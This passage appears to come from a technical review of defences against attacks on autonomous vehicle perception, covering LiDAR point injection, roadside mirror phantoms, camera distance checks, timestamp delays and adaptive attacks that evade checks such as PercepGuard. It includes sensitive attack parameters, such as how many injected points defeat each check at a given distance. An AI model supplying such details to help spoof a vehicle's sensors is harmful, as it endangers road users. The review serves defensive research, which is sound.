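CARLO, the defence that Sun and colleagues built, measures how far beams penetrate a detected car. Its more accurate test divides the bounding box into cubes with sides of 25 centimetres and counts the share that beams have passed through. The front of a real car keeps beams out of most of the box, but they pass freely between the points of a fake one. The test separated real and fake cars cleanly but took about 100 milliseconds per car. A faster test uses only the points in the part of the scan that the box covers, as seen from the LiDAR:

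$$g = \frac{N_{\text{behind}}}{N_{\text{in front}} + N_{\text{inside}} + N_{\text{behind}}}$$

In an invented example, a real car with 2,000 points inside its box and 100 behind it has a ratio of about 0.05, while a fake car with 60 points inside and 1,500 behind has a ratio of 0.96. CARLO uses this fast test for the obvious cases and the slower one for the rest, averaging 8.5 milliseconds per car.

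On about 11,300 KITTI scans, CARLO reduced the average attack success rate to 5.5%. In the 3,769 labelled scans, it removed about 95% of the fake cars, and at most 0.5% of the boxes it removed were real cars, all at least 40 metres away. This 0.5% depends on how many fakes the test contains, so it is not a false alarm rate. Without attacks, any box CARLO removes is either a real car or the detector's own mistake, such as a flower bed detected as a car. Removing such mistakes slightly improved normal detection.

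Sun and colleagues also tried an attack that shrinks the fake car's box to reduce the free space inside it. The attack failed, but it was not a demanding test because it could only move and rotate a fixed set of points as a whole.

CARLO does not work well for pedestrians. Hau and colleagues placed fake pedestrians 6 metres ahead and found that the penetration ratios of real and fake ones overlapped between 0.5 and 0.8. The free-space test could not separate them either, because a pedestrian's box is so small that a few points fill most of it.

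Their own defence, Shadow-Catcher, examines the region behind the object instead. It draws lines from the LiDAR past the edges of the box and checks the lowest 20 centimetres above the ground between them, which excludes points from branches and road signs. Since stray points also occur behind real objects, each point receives a weight

$$w = 2^{-(a+b)/\alpha}$$

where $a$ rises from 0 at the object to 1 at the far end of the region, $b$ rises from 0 on the centre line to 1 at the side, and $\alpha$ controls how quickly the weight falls. Points directly behind the object therefore count most. Shadow-Catcher averages the weights, rescales the result to between 0 and 1, and treats the region as anomalous if the score is above 0.2.

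Because the score is an average, a single point injected directly behind a real car can make it high, so an attacker could try to make a real car look fake. A second step therefore groups the points into clusters. Behind a fake car, returns from the road form many clusters, while a few injected points behind a real car form few or none. Hau and colleagues calculated that an attacker would have to inject at least 200 points to make the region behind a typical real object look like the region behind a fake one.

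Hau and colleagues tested Shadow-Catcher on 600 KITTI scenes, each with a fake car, pedestrian or cyclist 5 to 8 metres ahead. It detected 94% of the fakes, with a false alarm rate of 6.9% per object. KITTI scenes contain about five labelled objects on average, so if errors are independent, about 30% of scans would contain at least one false alarm, although the second step can correct some of them. The bounding boxes came from the dataset's labels, and boxes from a real detector fit less tightly. They also limit the method to objects within 10 metres, because further away, 200 false points can replace so many road returns that a fake car has a convincing empty region behind it.

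The same principle can help find hidden objects. In *Using 3D Shadows to Detect Object Hiding Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Hau and Demetriou (2022) searched for empty regions and then located the obstacles that caused them. This works if an attack has fooled the detector but the object still blocks the beams.

Fixed rules have trouble with real objects that look abnormal. For instance, a nearby car half hidden behind another has few points for its distance, just as a fake car does. In *Exorcising "Wraith"*, Xiao, Pan and colleagues (2023) therefore trained a neural network to judge "objectness", the degree to which a small part of the scene belongs to a real object. They divide the space into vertical columns. For each column that overlaps a detected box, the network takes the points inside the column and their distance from the LiDAR, and predicts whether the points belong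 to a real object. They keep the box only if the network predicts this for most of the columns.

Xiao and colleagues compared defences at settings that reduced normal detection performance by similar amounts. Their defence removed at least 70% of fake cars in most cases, while the best earlier defence removed less than 30%. The earlier defence's result is far below the 95% reported for CARLO, but Xiao and colleagues used three different attacks, and CARLO was designed mainly for one kind. They also ran their defence inside Apollo 6.0.0 in a closed-loop simulation.

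Such a defence can mistakenly delete a real car. Xiao and colleagues consider this tolerable because a tracker keeps an object through many missed frames but needs several detections to create one. This argument is sound for occasional errors, but if the car's shape or position caused the error, the defence may delete the car in many consecutive scans, until the tracker drops it too.

### Comparing one scan with the last ten

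A sudden appearance can also reveal a fake object. *ADoPT* (Cho, Cao and colleagues, 2023) described a defence that compares the points of consecutive scans without relying on bounding boxes. It estimates how each point has moved, shifts the points of the last ten scans to their expected current positions and merges them with the new scan. It then groups nearby points into clusters and discards every cluster that contains an old point. Any remaining cluster consists entirely of new points and may be an injected object.

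A fake object can disturb the motion estimate itself. The estimate tries to match every point in one scan to a nearby point in the next, so it may pull real points towards the fake ones, which then seem to have a history. ADoPT therefore adds a penalty when points of the same cluster move differently. In slightly simplified form, the penalty is

$$L_{\text{coherence}} = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j\ \text{in the same cluster}} \left\| f_i - f_j \right\|^2$$

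where $f_i$ is the estimated movement of point $i$ and $N$ is the number of points that belong to clusters.

On nuScenes, ADoPT detected 97.2% of scans with an injected car of up to 200 points, 98.3% of those with an injected cyclist and 95.2% of those with an injected pedestrian. It raised false alarms on 4.5% of attack-free scans. When the injected cars had at most 64 points, the detection rate fell to 85.4% and the false alarm rate rose to 9.3%.

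| Defence | Dataset | Fakes detected or removed | Errors on real objects or scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLO | KITTI | About 95% of cars | At most 0.5% of removed boxes were real |
| Shadow-Catcher | KITTI | 94% of cars, pedestrians and cyclists | 6.9% of real objects |
| Objectness test | KITTI and own recordings | At least 70% of cars in most cases | Smaller loss of precision than earlier defences |
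| ADoPT, dense fakes | nuScenes | 97.2% of cars | 4.5% of attack-free scans |
| ADoPT, sparse fakes | nuScenes | 85.4% of cars | 9.3% of attack-free scans |

The rows use different units and different attacks, so they can't be used to rank the defences. When Cho and colleagues tested CARLO on their own data, it raised an alarm almost as often in scans without an attack (47.2%) as in scans with a dense fake car (48.0%). They attribute this to bounding boxes that are wrong or fit loosely. The LiDAR in nuScenes also has 32 beams, half as many as in KITTI, so there are fewer points to test.

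ADoPT's reported rates are probably optimistic. Cho and colleagues chose different cluster settings for dense and sparse attacks, but nobody can know in advance which kind a vehicle will face. They also chose the settings based on the same rates they report. ADoPT is also slow. Each check takes 2.1 seconds, during which a vehicle at 30 mph travels 28 metres. A faster version takes 0.7 seconds but keeps only about 87% of the accuracy.

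The tests also covered only fake objects that appear in a single scan. If the attack continues, the fake object has a history from the second scan onwards. Cho and colleagues suggest deleting suspicious points immediately, before they enter the history, but at ten scans per second, 21 more scans arrive before the first result.

### When the attacker has more points

The limit of 200 points is out of date. According to *ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026), an attack called PLA-LiDAR injected up to 4,200 points and made two common detectors report false objects in 51% to 98% of cases. Another attack used electromagnetic interference to inject 16,000 points. Sato and colleagues showed in 2025 that 1,000 points arranged as a wall can trigger emergency braking.

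To imitate a solid body perfectly, an attacker needs one false point for every beam that would hit it. The KITTI counts give a rough estimate of that number. If a car returns 2,040 points at about 7.5 metres, then it returns about $115{,}000/r^2$ at a distance of $r$ metres, and a pedestrian returns about $25{,}600/r^2$. The table shows the distance beyond which a given number of points would be enough.

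| Injected points | Fake car | Fake pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 24 m | 11 m |
| 1,000 | 11 m | 5 m |
| 4,200 | 5 m | 2.5 m |

These distances favour the attacker, because they assume that every false point lands accurately on its own beam. They also depend on the sensor, since a LiDAR with twice as many vertical beams doubles the number of points needed. But if the attacker has enough points, no beam passes through the fake car, the region behind it is empty and the car's point density is normal, so CARLO, Shadow-Catcher and the objectness test have little to measure. Sun and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that, with around 1,500 well-placed points, a fake car could not be told from a real one at the model level, and argued that it would then be safer to brake.

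The ATLAS benchmark simulates such stronger attacks on recorded drives from the Waymo Open Dataset. Its phantom vehicles are made of real LiDAR measurements of other cars, placed 15 to 20 metres ahead, and the simulation applies occlusion beam by beam. A phantom point disappears if a real object stands in front of it, and almost always removes any real returns behind it. Each phantom lasts 32 scans, or 3.2 seconds, and has 100 to 1,000 points. By the estimate above, a car at that distance needs about 375 points, so the smallest phantoms would still let many beams through, but the largest would not.

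Zhang and colleagues tested nine detectors. Those that performed better on normal data were also better at finding real cars after an attack had deleted some of the cars' points, but they reported more phantoms. Nine models are a small sample, though Sun and colleagues similarly observed that their attack worked better as a detector became more accurate during training. Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to a standard training method that pastes cars from other scans into a scene. The detector learns to accept these pasted cars, which are rather like phantoms.

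Sensors have improved as well. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of attacks on LiDAR, describes an earlier study by Sato and colleagues in which newer LiDARs varied the timing of their pulses at random and gave the pulses a recognisable pattern. An error of 10 nanoseconds moves a false point by 1.5 metres, so an attacker who cannot predict the timing will find it hard to arrange false points in the shape of a car. The realism of the phantoms in ATLAS therefore depends on the sensor.

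These features help less against attacks that remove points. An attacker can send pulses far more often than the LiDAR does, without matching its timing. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) describes the result as close to random noise and reports that the original scene cannot be recovered from the point cloud alone. The 2025 attack by Sato and colleagues sends pulses only while the sensor scans the target, and it removed 90% to 100% of the points in sectors 10 to 60 degrees wide. CARLO, Shadow-Catcher and the objectness test all start from a detected object, so they have nothing to examine when the object goes undetected. A sector with no returns, even from the road, is suspicious, but open sky and surfaces that reflect little light also leave gaps.

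False points can also mislead the vehicle about its own position, as Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) showed in *D-SLAMSpoof*.

### Phantoms made of real reflections

A mirror can create a phantom without any injected light. In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) placed flat mirrors at the roadside. A beam hits the mirror, continues to a real object and returns along the same path. The LiDAR assumes that the beam travelled in a straight line, so it records a point behind the mirror at the distance

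$$d = d_{\text{LiDAR to mirror}} + d_{\text{mirror to object}}$$

If a mirror 6 metres away reflects the side of the ego vehicle, a phantom car appears about 12 metres away. The mirrors cost about $60, and a real test vehicle running Autoware braked for such a phantom.

The reflection is consistent with most of the rules that injected points break. The beams have travelled 12 metres, so the phantom has roughly the point density of a real object at that distance. The reflected car also blocks beams, so the region behind the phantom can be empty. The phantom persists from scan to scan. Checking pulse patterns doesn't expose it either, because the light comes from the vehicle's own LiDAR.

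*MirrorGuard* (Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues, 2026) applies the same physics to the mirror instead of the phantom. Every beam that forms the phantom hits the mirror, which is opaque, so no point behind it can be a direct measurement. The light also loses energy at the mirror twice. If the mirror reflects a share $\rho$ of the light, the strength of the returning signal is multiplied by $\rho^2$, or 0.81 for a mirror that reflects 90%. Dark asphalt also returns a weak signal, so MirrorGuard uses brightness only to confirm a phantom behind a suspected mirror. It searches for large flat surfaces, holds back the points behind them for a few scans and deletes those it confirms as reflections.

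On nine recordings of the real attack, MirrorGuard removed 96.31% of the phantom's points, and 98.30% of the points it removed were reflections. It left 99.99% of the other 22.9 million points untouched. These rates are per point, so they do not directly measure how often the vehicle would still brake, which Bouferroum and colleagues tested in a closed-loop simulation with Autoware. Without the defence, the vehicle stopped in every attack drive, and when another car was following, that car hit it from behind. With MirrorGuard, the original mirror attack caused no stops or crashes. Processing took 59 milliseconds per scan on average, less than the 100 milliseconds between scans of a typical LiDAR.

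The defence covers mirrors that are brighter than their surroundings and large enough to appear flat in the scan, as long as the phantom stays in view for several scans and is not too far behind the mirror. It does not cover curved mirrors, moving mirrors, or mirrors that hide objects. Yahia and colleagues hid a traffic cone from the LiDAR by using a mirror to deflect the beams that would have hit it. Comparing the LiDAR with a camera may not reveal the cone, because a mirror in front of it can also block the camera's view.

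## How can estimated distance, shape and position be checked?

A single image determines only the ratio of an object's size to its distance, so to check an estimated distance, a system has to know the object's size or measure something else. It can then calculate what a sensor should measure if the estimate is right and compare that with the actual measurement. The same method works for other estimates, such as the course of a lane line or the vehicle's own position. In simulation, such comparisons catch large errors well. Small errors are much harder to catch because measurements from different sensors also differ in ordinary traffic.

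### What one camera can tell about distance

The size formula used earlier for stop signs applies here too. With the focal length $f$ in pixels, an object of height $H$ at distance $D$ has an image height of

$$h = \frac{f\,H}{D}$$

A pedestrian who is 1.7 metres tall and 20 metres away appears 85 pixels tall in an image from a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels. If the perception system reports the same box at 10 metres, the pedestrian would have to be $hD/f = 0.85$ metres tall, which is too short for an adult.

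The check can't be very strict, though, because it also has to accept children. If it allows heights from 1.0 to 2.0 metres, the system could report the 1.7-metre pedestrian anywhere from 11.8 to 23.5 metres away without triggering an alarm. It could also report a 1.0-metre child who is 12 metres away as 24 metres away, since the box would fit a 2.0-metre adult at that distance. A car at 30 mph needs 15 metres to stop even with hard braking, so the planner would calculate that it had 9 metres to spare when the car could no longer stop before reaching the child.

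The check is more useful for vehicles, which vary less in height. Chen and colleagues made a nearby car seem 34.5 metres further away on average. At the same focal length, a car 1.5 metres tall and 15 metres away is 100 pixels tall in the image. If its distance were reported as 49.5 metres, it would have to be almost 5 metres tall. But for cars further away, the average error was only 8 to 9 metres. If the same car were 70 metres away and reported at 78.5 metres, its implied height would be 1.68 metres, which is normal for a car.

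Errors in the box also affect the calculated distance more at long range. If the box around the 1.7-metre pedestrian is 5 pixels too short, the calculated distance rises from 20 to 21 metres. At 60 metres, where the pedestrian is only 28 pixels tall, the same error raises it to 73 metres.

Even a perfect box leaves the object's distance ambiguous. A 0.85-metre-tall picture of a person, seen from 10 metres away, is 85 pixels tall, the same as a 1.7-metre pedestrian at 20 metres. If the system assumes a normal height, it reports a pedestrian at 20 metres, and the detection passes the size check.

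### A second measurement

The table compares the real pedestrian with the half-size picture. It assumes that both stand on a flat road and that the camera is 1.5 metres above it.

| Measurement | Pedestrian at 20 m | Picture at 10 m |
|---|---|---|
| Height in the image | 85 pixels | 85 pixels |
| Lower edge, below the horizon | 75 pixels | 150 pixels |
| Sideways shift between two cameras 0.5 m apart | 25 pixels | 50 pixels |
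| Height after the vehicle drives 1.34 m closer | 91 pixels | 98 pixels |
| LiDAR range | 20 m | 10 m |

The method in the second row uses the point where the object meets the road. If the camera is at height $H_c$ and the object's lower edge appears $y$ pixels below the horizon, the distance is $D = fH_c/y$. An attacker can defeat this by raising the picture, for instance by putting it on the back of a van. If its lower edge is 0.75 metres above the road, the picture looks exactly like the pedestrian at 20 metres, including the position of the feet. The calculation also depends on the system's estimate of where the horizon is. If the car tilts forwards or backwards by 1 degree, the horizon moves by about 17 pixels, and the pedestrian at 20 metres seems to be 16 or 26 metres away.

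The next two rows rely on parallax, the change in an object's apparent position or size when the viewpoint changes. Two cameras take their images at the same moment, so the object's shift between the images depends only on its distance. A single moving camera takes its images at different moments, and the object may move between them. If the picture is mounted on a vehicle travelling at the ego vehicle's speed, it doesn't appear to grow. More generally, an object twice as far away that approaches twice as fast appears to grow at the same rate, so one moving camera can measure the time until a collision but not the distance.

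LiDAR measures distance directly, which resolves the ambiguity as long as nobody is spoofing the sensor and the system assigns the right laser points to the box. Assigning them correctly requires the two sensors to be well aligned.

### Testing many points instead of one box

Xu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *PhyScout*, applied parallax to many small features of the scene. PhyScout finds distinctive points in each camera image, such as corners and edges, and calculates their 3D positions from earlier frames. It then moves these 3D points by the predicted motion, projects them into the current image and matches each to the nearest similar feature. In simplified form, the error is the average gap between the projected points $\hat{z}_i$ and the observed ones $z_i$:

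$$e = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left\| z_i - \hat{z}_i \right\|$$

PhyScout tests a reported obstacle by replacing the depth of the points inside its box with the reported distance. Suppose an attacker has created a phantom car 10 metres ahead, and the box actually contains a kerb 40 metres away. A point on the kerb 2 metres to the side should appear 50 pixels from the centre of the image. The false depth places it 200 pixels from the centre, so the error is large.

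For a hidden object, PhyScout reverses this reasoning. It predicts where the missing box should be and checks whether the old points are still there. If they are, the object is still present and the detector has missed it.

| Attack | PhyScout raises an alarm if |
|---|---|
| The vehicle's position jumps | the position changes by more than 20 but the image error stays low |
| The vehicle's position drifts | the error over the whole image exceeds 40 |
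| A false obstacle appears | the error inside the box exceeds 10 |
| A real obstacle disappears | the error in its predicted place stays below 10 |
| An object changes class | the error inside its box stays below 10 |

The last two rules need a correct initial detection. If an attack hides a parked car from the first frame onward, there is no earlier box to predict from. If the detector labels a car as a bird from the start, there is no class change to detect.

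PhyScout detected all five attacks in simulation with CARLA and Apollo 7.0. It needed 55 to 75 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, less than the 208 milliseconds Apollo took to turn a false perception into a control command. However, Xu and colleagues created the attacks by rewriting messages inside Apollo, so the camera images stayed unchanged. They acknowledge that a physical object could also alter the points that PhyScout extracts. They chose the thresholds by comparing normal scenes with attacked ones, so it isn't surprising that the two groups separate well.

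In PhyScout's physical test, a small indoor robot approached printed stop signs from 5 metres away at 1 metre per second. PhyScout detected every manipulated sign and raised no false alarms. The paper gives the number of trials as twenty in one place and ten in another. With so few trials, the true false alarm rate could still be 14% or more. The threat model excludes darkness, heavy fog, and pictures that cover the target or add a new symbol to it. The image of a pedestrian on a screen on the back of a car would therefore probably be out of scope.

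Two further tests suggest that the error over a whole image is hard to manipulate. In a scene at a traffic light, the researchers had to displace more than 62% of the points to disturb the result, and small patches designed to raise the error had almost no effect. But the tests did not measure how hard it is to raise the error inside a single car's box, which is all an attacker needs to do to hide that car. The box contains far fewer points than the whole image, and a single patch may cover many of them.

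### Does the vehicle move as it thinks it does?

The same comparison can reveal errors in the vehicle's estimate of its own motion. If the vehicle drives straight ahead but its estimate includes a sideways movement of 0.2 metres, the estimate predicts that a point 10 metres ahead will shift by 20 pixels and a point 40 metres ahead by 5, but the image shows neither shift.

*Detecting Perception-based Attacks using Visual Odometry* (Xu, Deng and Zhang, 2025) extends PhyScout's method from cars to other robots. The paper reports that the method detected 99.5% of attacks in clear weather and on rainy nights. It is unclear what this percentage counts, because the paper describes ten simulations for each attack and condition. Four attacks in two conditions would make 80 runs, and no whole number of successes out of 80 gives 99.5%. The paper also doesn't independently confirm PhyScout's results,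 since three researchers worked on both versions of the method and the simulated example reaches the same peak error of 132 as PhyScout's.

In fog, this method and the two defences it was compared with, including PercepGuard, all had a detection rate of 0%. Fog blurs the features that the method needs and makes the detector's boxes flicker. On simulated motorways, the method raised false alarms because the scene changed too quickly for it to follow enough points. The paper doesn't give the rate of these false alarms.

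*VisionGuard*, by Han, Wang and colleagues (2024), predicts the vehicle's state from its recent past and compares the prediction with the state that perception currently implies. Suppose the detected lane lines imply that the vehicle is one metre further left than it was a tenth of a second ago. It would have had to slide sideways at 10 metres per second, so the detected lines are probably wrong. A shift of 2 centimetres every tenth of a second looks like ordinary steering, but it adds up to 30 centimetres in a second and a half. The code release lists nine attacks that the researchers evaluated in simulation and with physical objects. A different system from the University of Pennsylvania, also called *VisionGuard*, classifies input images as clean or adversarial.

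When the position comes from LiDAR, inertial sensors can serve as the second measurement. Many vehicles locate themselves with SLAM (simultaneous localization and mapping), which matches each laser scan to earlier ones. False laser points can distort this matching. Dead reckoning instead adds up the vehicle's accelerations, turns and wheel rotations from a known starting point, and false laser points have no effect on it. ISD-SLAM, which Nagata and colleagues presented in 2026, calculates

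$$D = w_{\text{ori}}\,E_{\text{orientation}} + w_{\text{speed}}\,E_{\text{speed}}$$

where $E_{\text{orientation}}$ measures how far the two estimates differ in direction, $E_{\text{speed}}$ how far they differ in speed, and the weights $w$ come from simulations. If $D$ exceeds a threshold, the vehicle discards the LiDAR position and continues by dead reckoning. After the attack, it restarts SLAM and joins the new path to the old one.

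In simulations on two courses, ISD-SLAM detected 97% of the attacked cases, and 96% of its alarms were correct. The second figure does not determine the false alarm rate, which also depends on how much of the test data was under attack. The rate would be about 4% if half of the data was under attack and about 0.4% if a tenth was.

Switching to dead reckoning helps only briefly. Nagata and colleagues cite an estimate that an error of 0.29 metres can take a vehicle out of its lane on an ordinary road. At 30 mph, a heading error of 1 degree shifts the estimated position sideways by 0.23 metres per second, so the error exceeds 0.29 metres after about 1.2 seconds. ISD-SLAM also assumes a constant velocity between the detection of the attack and the restart. If the car brakes at 3.4 metres per second squared for two seconds of that period, its estimated position will be 6.8 metres too far ahead.

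An attacker could also try to stay below the threshold. A sideways drift of 0.1 metres per second changes the direction by only 0.4 degrees at 30 mph, but reaches 0.29 metres in three seconds. The experiments don't show whether ISD-SLAM would detect this drift. Nagata and colleagues measured the strength of their own attack by counting it as successful only if the error reached 3 metres. They also note that the weights are hard to choose if the route is not known beforehand.

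### Is there paint under the detected lane line?

A detected lane line is an estimated shape, and a system can check it by looking at the road along that shape. Xu, Ju and Wagner, in *Model-Agnostic Defense for Lane Detection against Adversarial Attack*, built a separate verifier for this in 2021. It works with any lane detector that outputs coordinates:

1. The verifier fits a smooth curve to the points of the detected line.
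2. At every step along the curve, it cuts out a narrow strip of pixels at right angles to it.
3. It stacks the strips into a small, straightened picture in which a true lane marking runs from top to bottom, however the road bends.
4. A network with only three layers classifies the picture as a real or a fake lane.

The researchers trained the network on true lanes and on curves that start on a true lane but leave it further ahead. An attack can make the lane detector report a line that bends to the right, but it is harder to also make the asphalt under that line look like paint.

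Without the verifier, the system accepted every fake lane. With it, the system rejected 96% of the fakes from attacks that changed each pixel slightly and at least 98% of those from patches. These results are for attackers who don't also target the verifier, and all the attacks were digital. The check added about 10% to the computing time.

According to the abstract, the system kept at least 95% of true lanes, which matches the detailed results of 94.7% to 96.1% to within rounding. If each true lane has a 4% chance of rejection and the errors are independent, the system rejects at least one true lane in 15% of images with four. A setting that rejects only 1% of true lanes misses 16% of the fakes from the pixel attack, compared with 3.6% at a setting that rejects 5%.

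Xu, Ju and Wagner measured the 98% on the curve the attacker intended rather than the one the detector found, because the patches rarely produced the intended lane. The overlap (IoU) between the intended and detected lanes averaged 0.21 for one type of patch and 0.08 for the other, compared with 0.72 for the pixel attack. The result shows that the verifier can recognise a curve without paint, but it is weaker evidence that the verifier can recognise the smaller deviations that patches actually cause.

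The verifier also cannot detect false lines made with real paint or tape, because they have the right texture. The same is true of old markings that remain visible after roadworks.

### Do the two streams show the same moment?

Comparing a camera image with a laser scan only makes sense if both show the same moment. The DejaVu attack prevents this by falsifying timestamps. Shahriar and colleagues argue that PhyScout would miss the attack, because a delay within the normal tolerance causes no obvious conflict between the sensors.

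*Detecting Temporal Misalignment Attacks in Multimodal Fusion for Autonomous Driving* describes Aion, a defence against such delays. Aion first learns to represent images and scans in a common form, in which matching pairs are similar and consecutive frames change smoothly. It then applies dynamic time warping, a standard method for aligning two sequences that may run at different speeds. If $c(i,j)$ is the difference between image $i$ and scan $j$, the lowest total cost of aligning the sequences up to that point is

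$$A(i,j) = c(i,j) + \min\{A(i-1,j),\ A(i,j-1),\ A(i-1,j-1)\}$$

If the streams are synchronised, the best-matching path pairs image 1 with scan 1, image 2 with scan 2 and so on. If the scans are three frames late, the best match for image 10 is labelled scan 13, and the path runs beside the diagonal. Aion computes a score from the path's deviation from the diagonal.

On the KITTI and nuScenes datasets, Aion's area under the ROC curve averaged 0.949 for attacks on the camera and was equally high for attacks on the LiDAR. This is a weaker result than a detection rate of 95%. If the scores of attacked and clean samples follow normal distributions with the same spread, Aion would detect about 75% of attacked samples at a false alarm rate of 5%, and only half at 1%.

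Some delays are harder to detect than others. Shahriar and colleagues found with their own detector that random delays resemble the small timing errors in any vehicle network. When the vehicle is waiting at a red light and nothing moves, an old scan looks the same as a new one. If both streams are late by the same amount, they match perfectly. This is why the tracking score barely fell when both sensors were five frames late, whereas Shahriar and colleagues found that it fell by 60.5% with random delays of up to five frames.

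The system needs a reference outside the two streams to detect a delay that affects both. Shahriar and colleagues suggest having the sensor hardware cryptographically sign timestamps and comparing the streams with data from the vehicle's motion sensors.

### Why sensors disagree without an attack

At night, a camera may miss a pedestrian that the LiDAR detects, because the LiDAR emits its own light. A LiDAR on the roof can detect objects behind a parked car that blocks the view of a lower camera. In both cases, the sensors disagree because they have correctly measured different things.

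Calibration errors are another common cause of mismatches between sensors. To compare two sensors, the system has to know exactly how they are mounted. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an error of 1 degree in the mounting angle shifts all the projected laser points by about 17 pixels. A pedestrian 0.5 metres wide is also about 17 pixels wide at 30 metres, so the pedestrian's laser points land beside the pedestrian in the image. At 10 metres, the pedestrian is 50 pixels wide and most of the points still land on the pedestrian.

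*UniLION* (2025), which presents a driving model that combines both sensors, says that misalignment may occur in most autonomous driving systems. When the researchers rotated the camera's assumed position by 1.5 degrees and moved it by 15 centimetres, the model performed about as well as before. A vehicle with such an error might therefore drive normally while a strict consistency check raised repeated alarms.

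The system can't easily rule out a calibration error either. *FlowCalib* (2026) describes a method that uses the movement of laser points to detect whether a LiDAR is misaligned with the vehicle. The method found 80% of the errors between 0.5 and 1 degree, but it also classified 187 of 714 correctly aligned cases (26%) as misaligned.

Timing causes disagreement even when nobody tampers with the sensors. A spinning LiDAR measures different objects at different moments of its rotation, while a camera records the whole image almost at once. In *CATS-V2V* (2025), a dataset recorded in difficult traffic and weather, pairing images and scans by timestamp left the objects from the two sensors 61.5 pixels apart on average, and only 39% overlapped with an IoU of at least 0.5. The best correction tested, which finds the right image for each object separately, reduced the average gap only to 49.8 pixels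 and raised the share to 59%. Even after that correction, a check that required an IoU of 0.5 would have raised false alarms for roughly 40% of the objects.

A model's own errors can also break a consistency rule. In the 2018 Uber crash, the system kept changing the pedestrian's label, which would look like an attack under PhyScout's rule for changes of class. An alarm would have been useful there, even though it would have wrongly indicated an attack.

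### How one object can mislead two sensors

If a camera and a LiDAR each miss an object in 10% of cases, and their errors are independent, both miss it in only 1%. An attacker can remove that independence. If one cause makes both sensors fail, they may both miss the object in as many as 10% of cases, and comparing their outputs will not reveal that it was missed.

In 2021, Cao and colleagues demonstrated such a common cause in *Invisible for both camera and lidar*, using a single physical object to mislead both sensors. This is possible because an object's shape affects both its appearance in the image and the pattern of laser points it returns. The attacker does not need to send false signals to either sensor or synchronise two separate attacks. Shahriar and colleagues cite this work and a 2024 attack on sensor fusion by Zhu and colleagues, and conclude that having several sensors is not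 enough protection.

Such an object also satisfies most physical checks. It is solid, so it blocks laser beams, and it has a consistent size, distance and parallax. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), a dissertation that covers both DejaVu and Aion, describes a similar pattern across vehicle networks, communication and perception, where malicious behaviour often looks consistent and violates only deeper relationships.

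The stage at which the system makes the comparison therefore matters. If both detectors overlook the object, their lists of objects agree, so comparing only the lists cannot reveal the error. But the object still reflects laser pulses, leaves an empty region behind it and has visible edges that move as the vehicle approaches. A check that compares the list of objects with these raw measurements can still find the contradiction.

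## How well do these checks hold against an attacker who knows them?

PercepGuard, which checks an object's label against its movement, detected 99% of the attacks designed to evade it in one test and 3% in another. Results for other checks vary almost as much. An attacker can defeat a check by producing a false scene that obeys its rule, unless some of the evidence the check uses is impossible to falsify or would take equipment that is impractical on a road.

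### Two goals, one change

An ordinary attacker only has to mislead the driving system. An adaptive attacker also has to satisfy the check, and the same change to the scene must do both. Man and colleagues describe this as a search for the smallest change $\delta$ to a video $x$ that meets both conditions. With the physical limits written out, the problem is

$$\min_{\delta \in P} \|\delta\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad c(x+\delta) = c^*, \quad c'(x+\delta) = c^*$$

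Here $c$ is the detector's label, $c'$ is the label PercepGuard infers from the track, and $c^*$ is the false label the attacker wants. The set $P$ contains the physically possible changes, such as patterns that fit on a screen of a given size.

The check stops an attacker who knows about it if no change in $P$ meets both conditions, or if every change that does is too difficult or conspicuous to use. Otherwise, it stops only attackers who don't know about it.

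The second condition can also make the attack on the detector fail more often, which a detection rate doesn't show. Man and colleagues therefore also calculate the share of attempts that fool the detector and go unnoticed. If the attack fools the detector in a share $m$ of attempts and the check catches a share $d$ of those, it is

$$m\,(1-d)$$

With the largest patches tested on real driving videos, attackers who ignored PercepGuard's check fooled the detector in 92.9% of attempts, and PercepGuard caught all of these. Attackers who knew the check fooled the detector in 87.6% of attempts, but PercepGuard caught only 85.7% of these, so about one attempt in eight fooled the detector without being caught.

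### Evidence the attacker cannot reach

In these tests, PercepGuard used only the boxes. Its detection rate for adaptive attacks fell as the patches grew, from 98.7% for patches of 20 by 20 pixels to 85.7% for 60 by 60, in images 416 pixels wide. A larger patch gives the attacker more control over the shape of the box. If the box becomes tall and narrow, a car ahead can pass as a pedestrian.

On simulated videos, PercepGuard also received the ego vehicle's velocity and the object's velocity relative to it, and it detected 99.4% of adaptive attacks with the largest patches. These velocities can expose an attack even when the box has a pedestrian's shape, because a pedestrian can't keep a constant distance from a vehicle travelling at 30 mph.

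Man and colleagues then let the attacker falsify the velocities as well. With a false relative velocity, PercepGuard still detected 97.9% of attacks, partly because the growth of the box also shows how fast an object is approaching. With a false ego velocity, the rate fell to 85.3%, and with both it fell to 72.7%. This is lower than the 85.7% detected without any velocities, although the two tests used different videos. They explain that a larger model can be attacked in more ways. They consider the combined attack extremely difficult, since the attacker would have to understand three systems and synchronise three attacks, and falsifying the speed sensor requires equipment within a few centimetres of the vehicle.

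The velocities helped even more when the attacker could change most of the image. In one test, the attacker could alter everything except the sky. PercepGuard detected 42.4% of these attacks without velocities and 96.9% with them. (The paper gives the attacker's success rate without velocities as 62.7%, but its own formula gives 50.8%.)

The abstract reports a 99% detection rate against adaptive attacks and a 5% false alarm rate. On real videos, the false alarm rate was 5%, but detection came close to 99% only for the smallest patches. On the simulated videos, the velocities raised detection to 99.4%, but the false alarm rate was about 8%.

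The road tests also favoured the defence. The screen was 40 inches across, which at 5 metres corresponds to the smallest patch in the digital tests. The attackers' efforts to control the boxes made the boxes less steady. Adaptive patterns fooled the detector in 45.5% of attempts with the screen and 20% with the projector, and PercepGuard caught every one of those attacks. The percentages would fit 5 of 11 and 2 of 10 attempts. If only seven attacks fooled the detector, PercepGuard's true detection rate could still be as low as 65%.

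A 60-by-60 patch would need a display of about 120 inches, which Man and colleagues estimate would cost $40,000. A widescreen display of that size is about 2.7 metres wide, so it would stick out on both sides of a car, though a lorry could carry it.

### How strong the disturbance has to be

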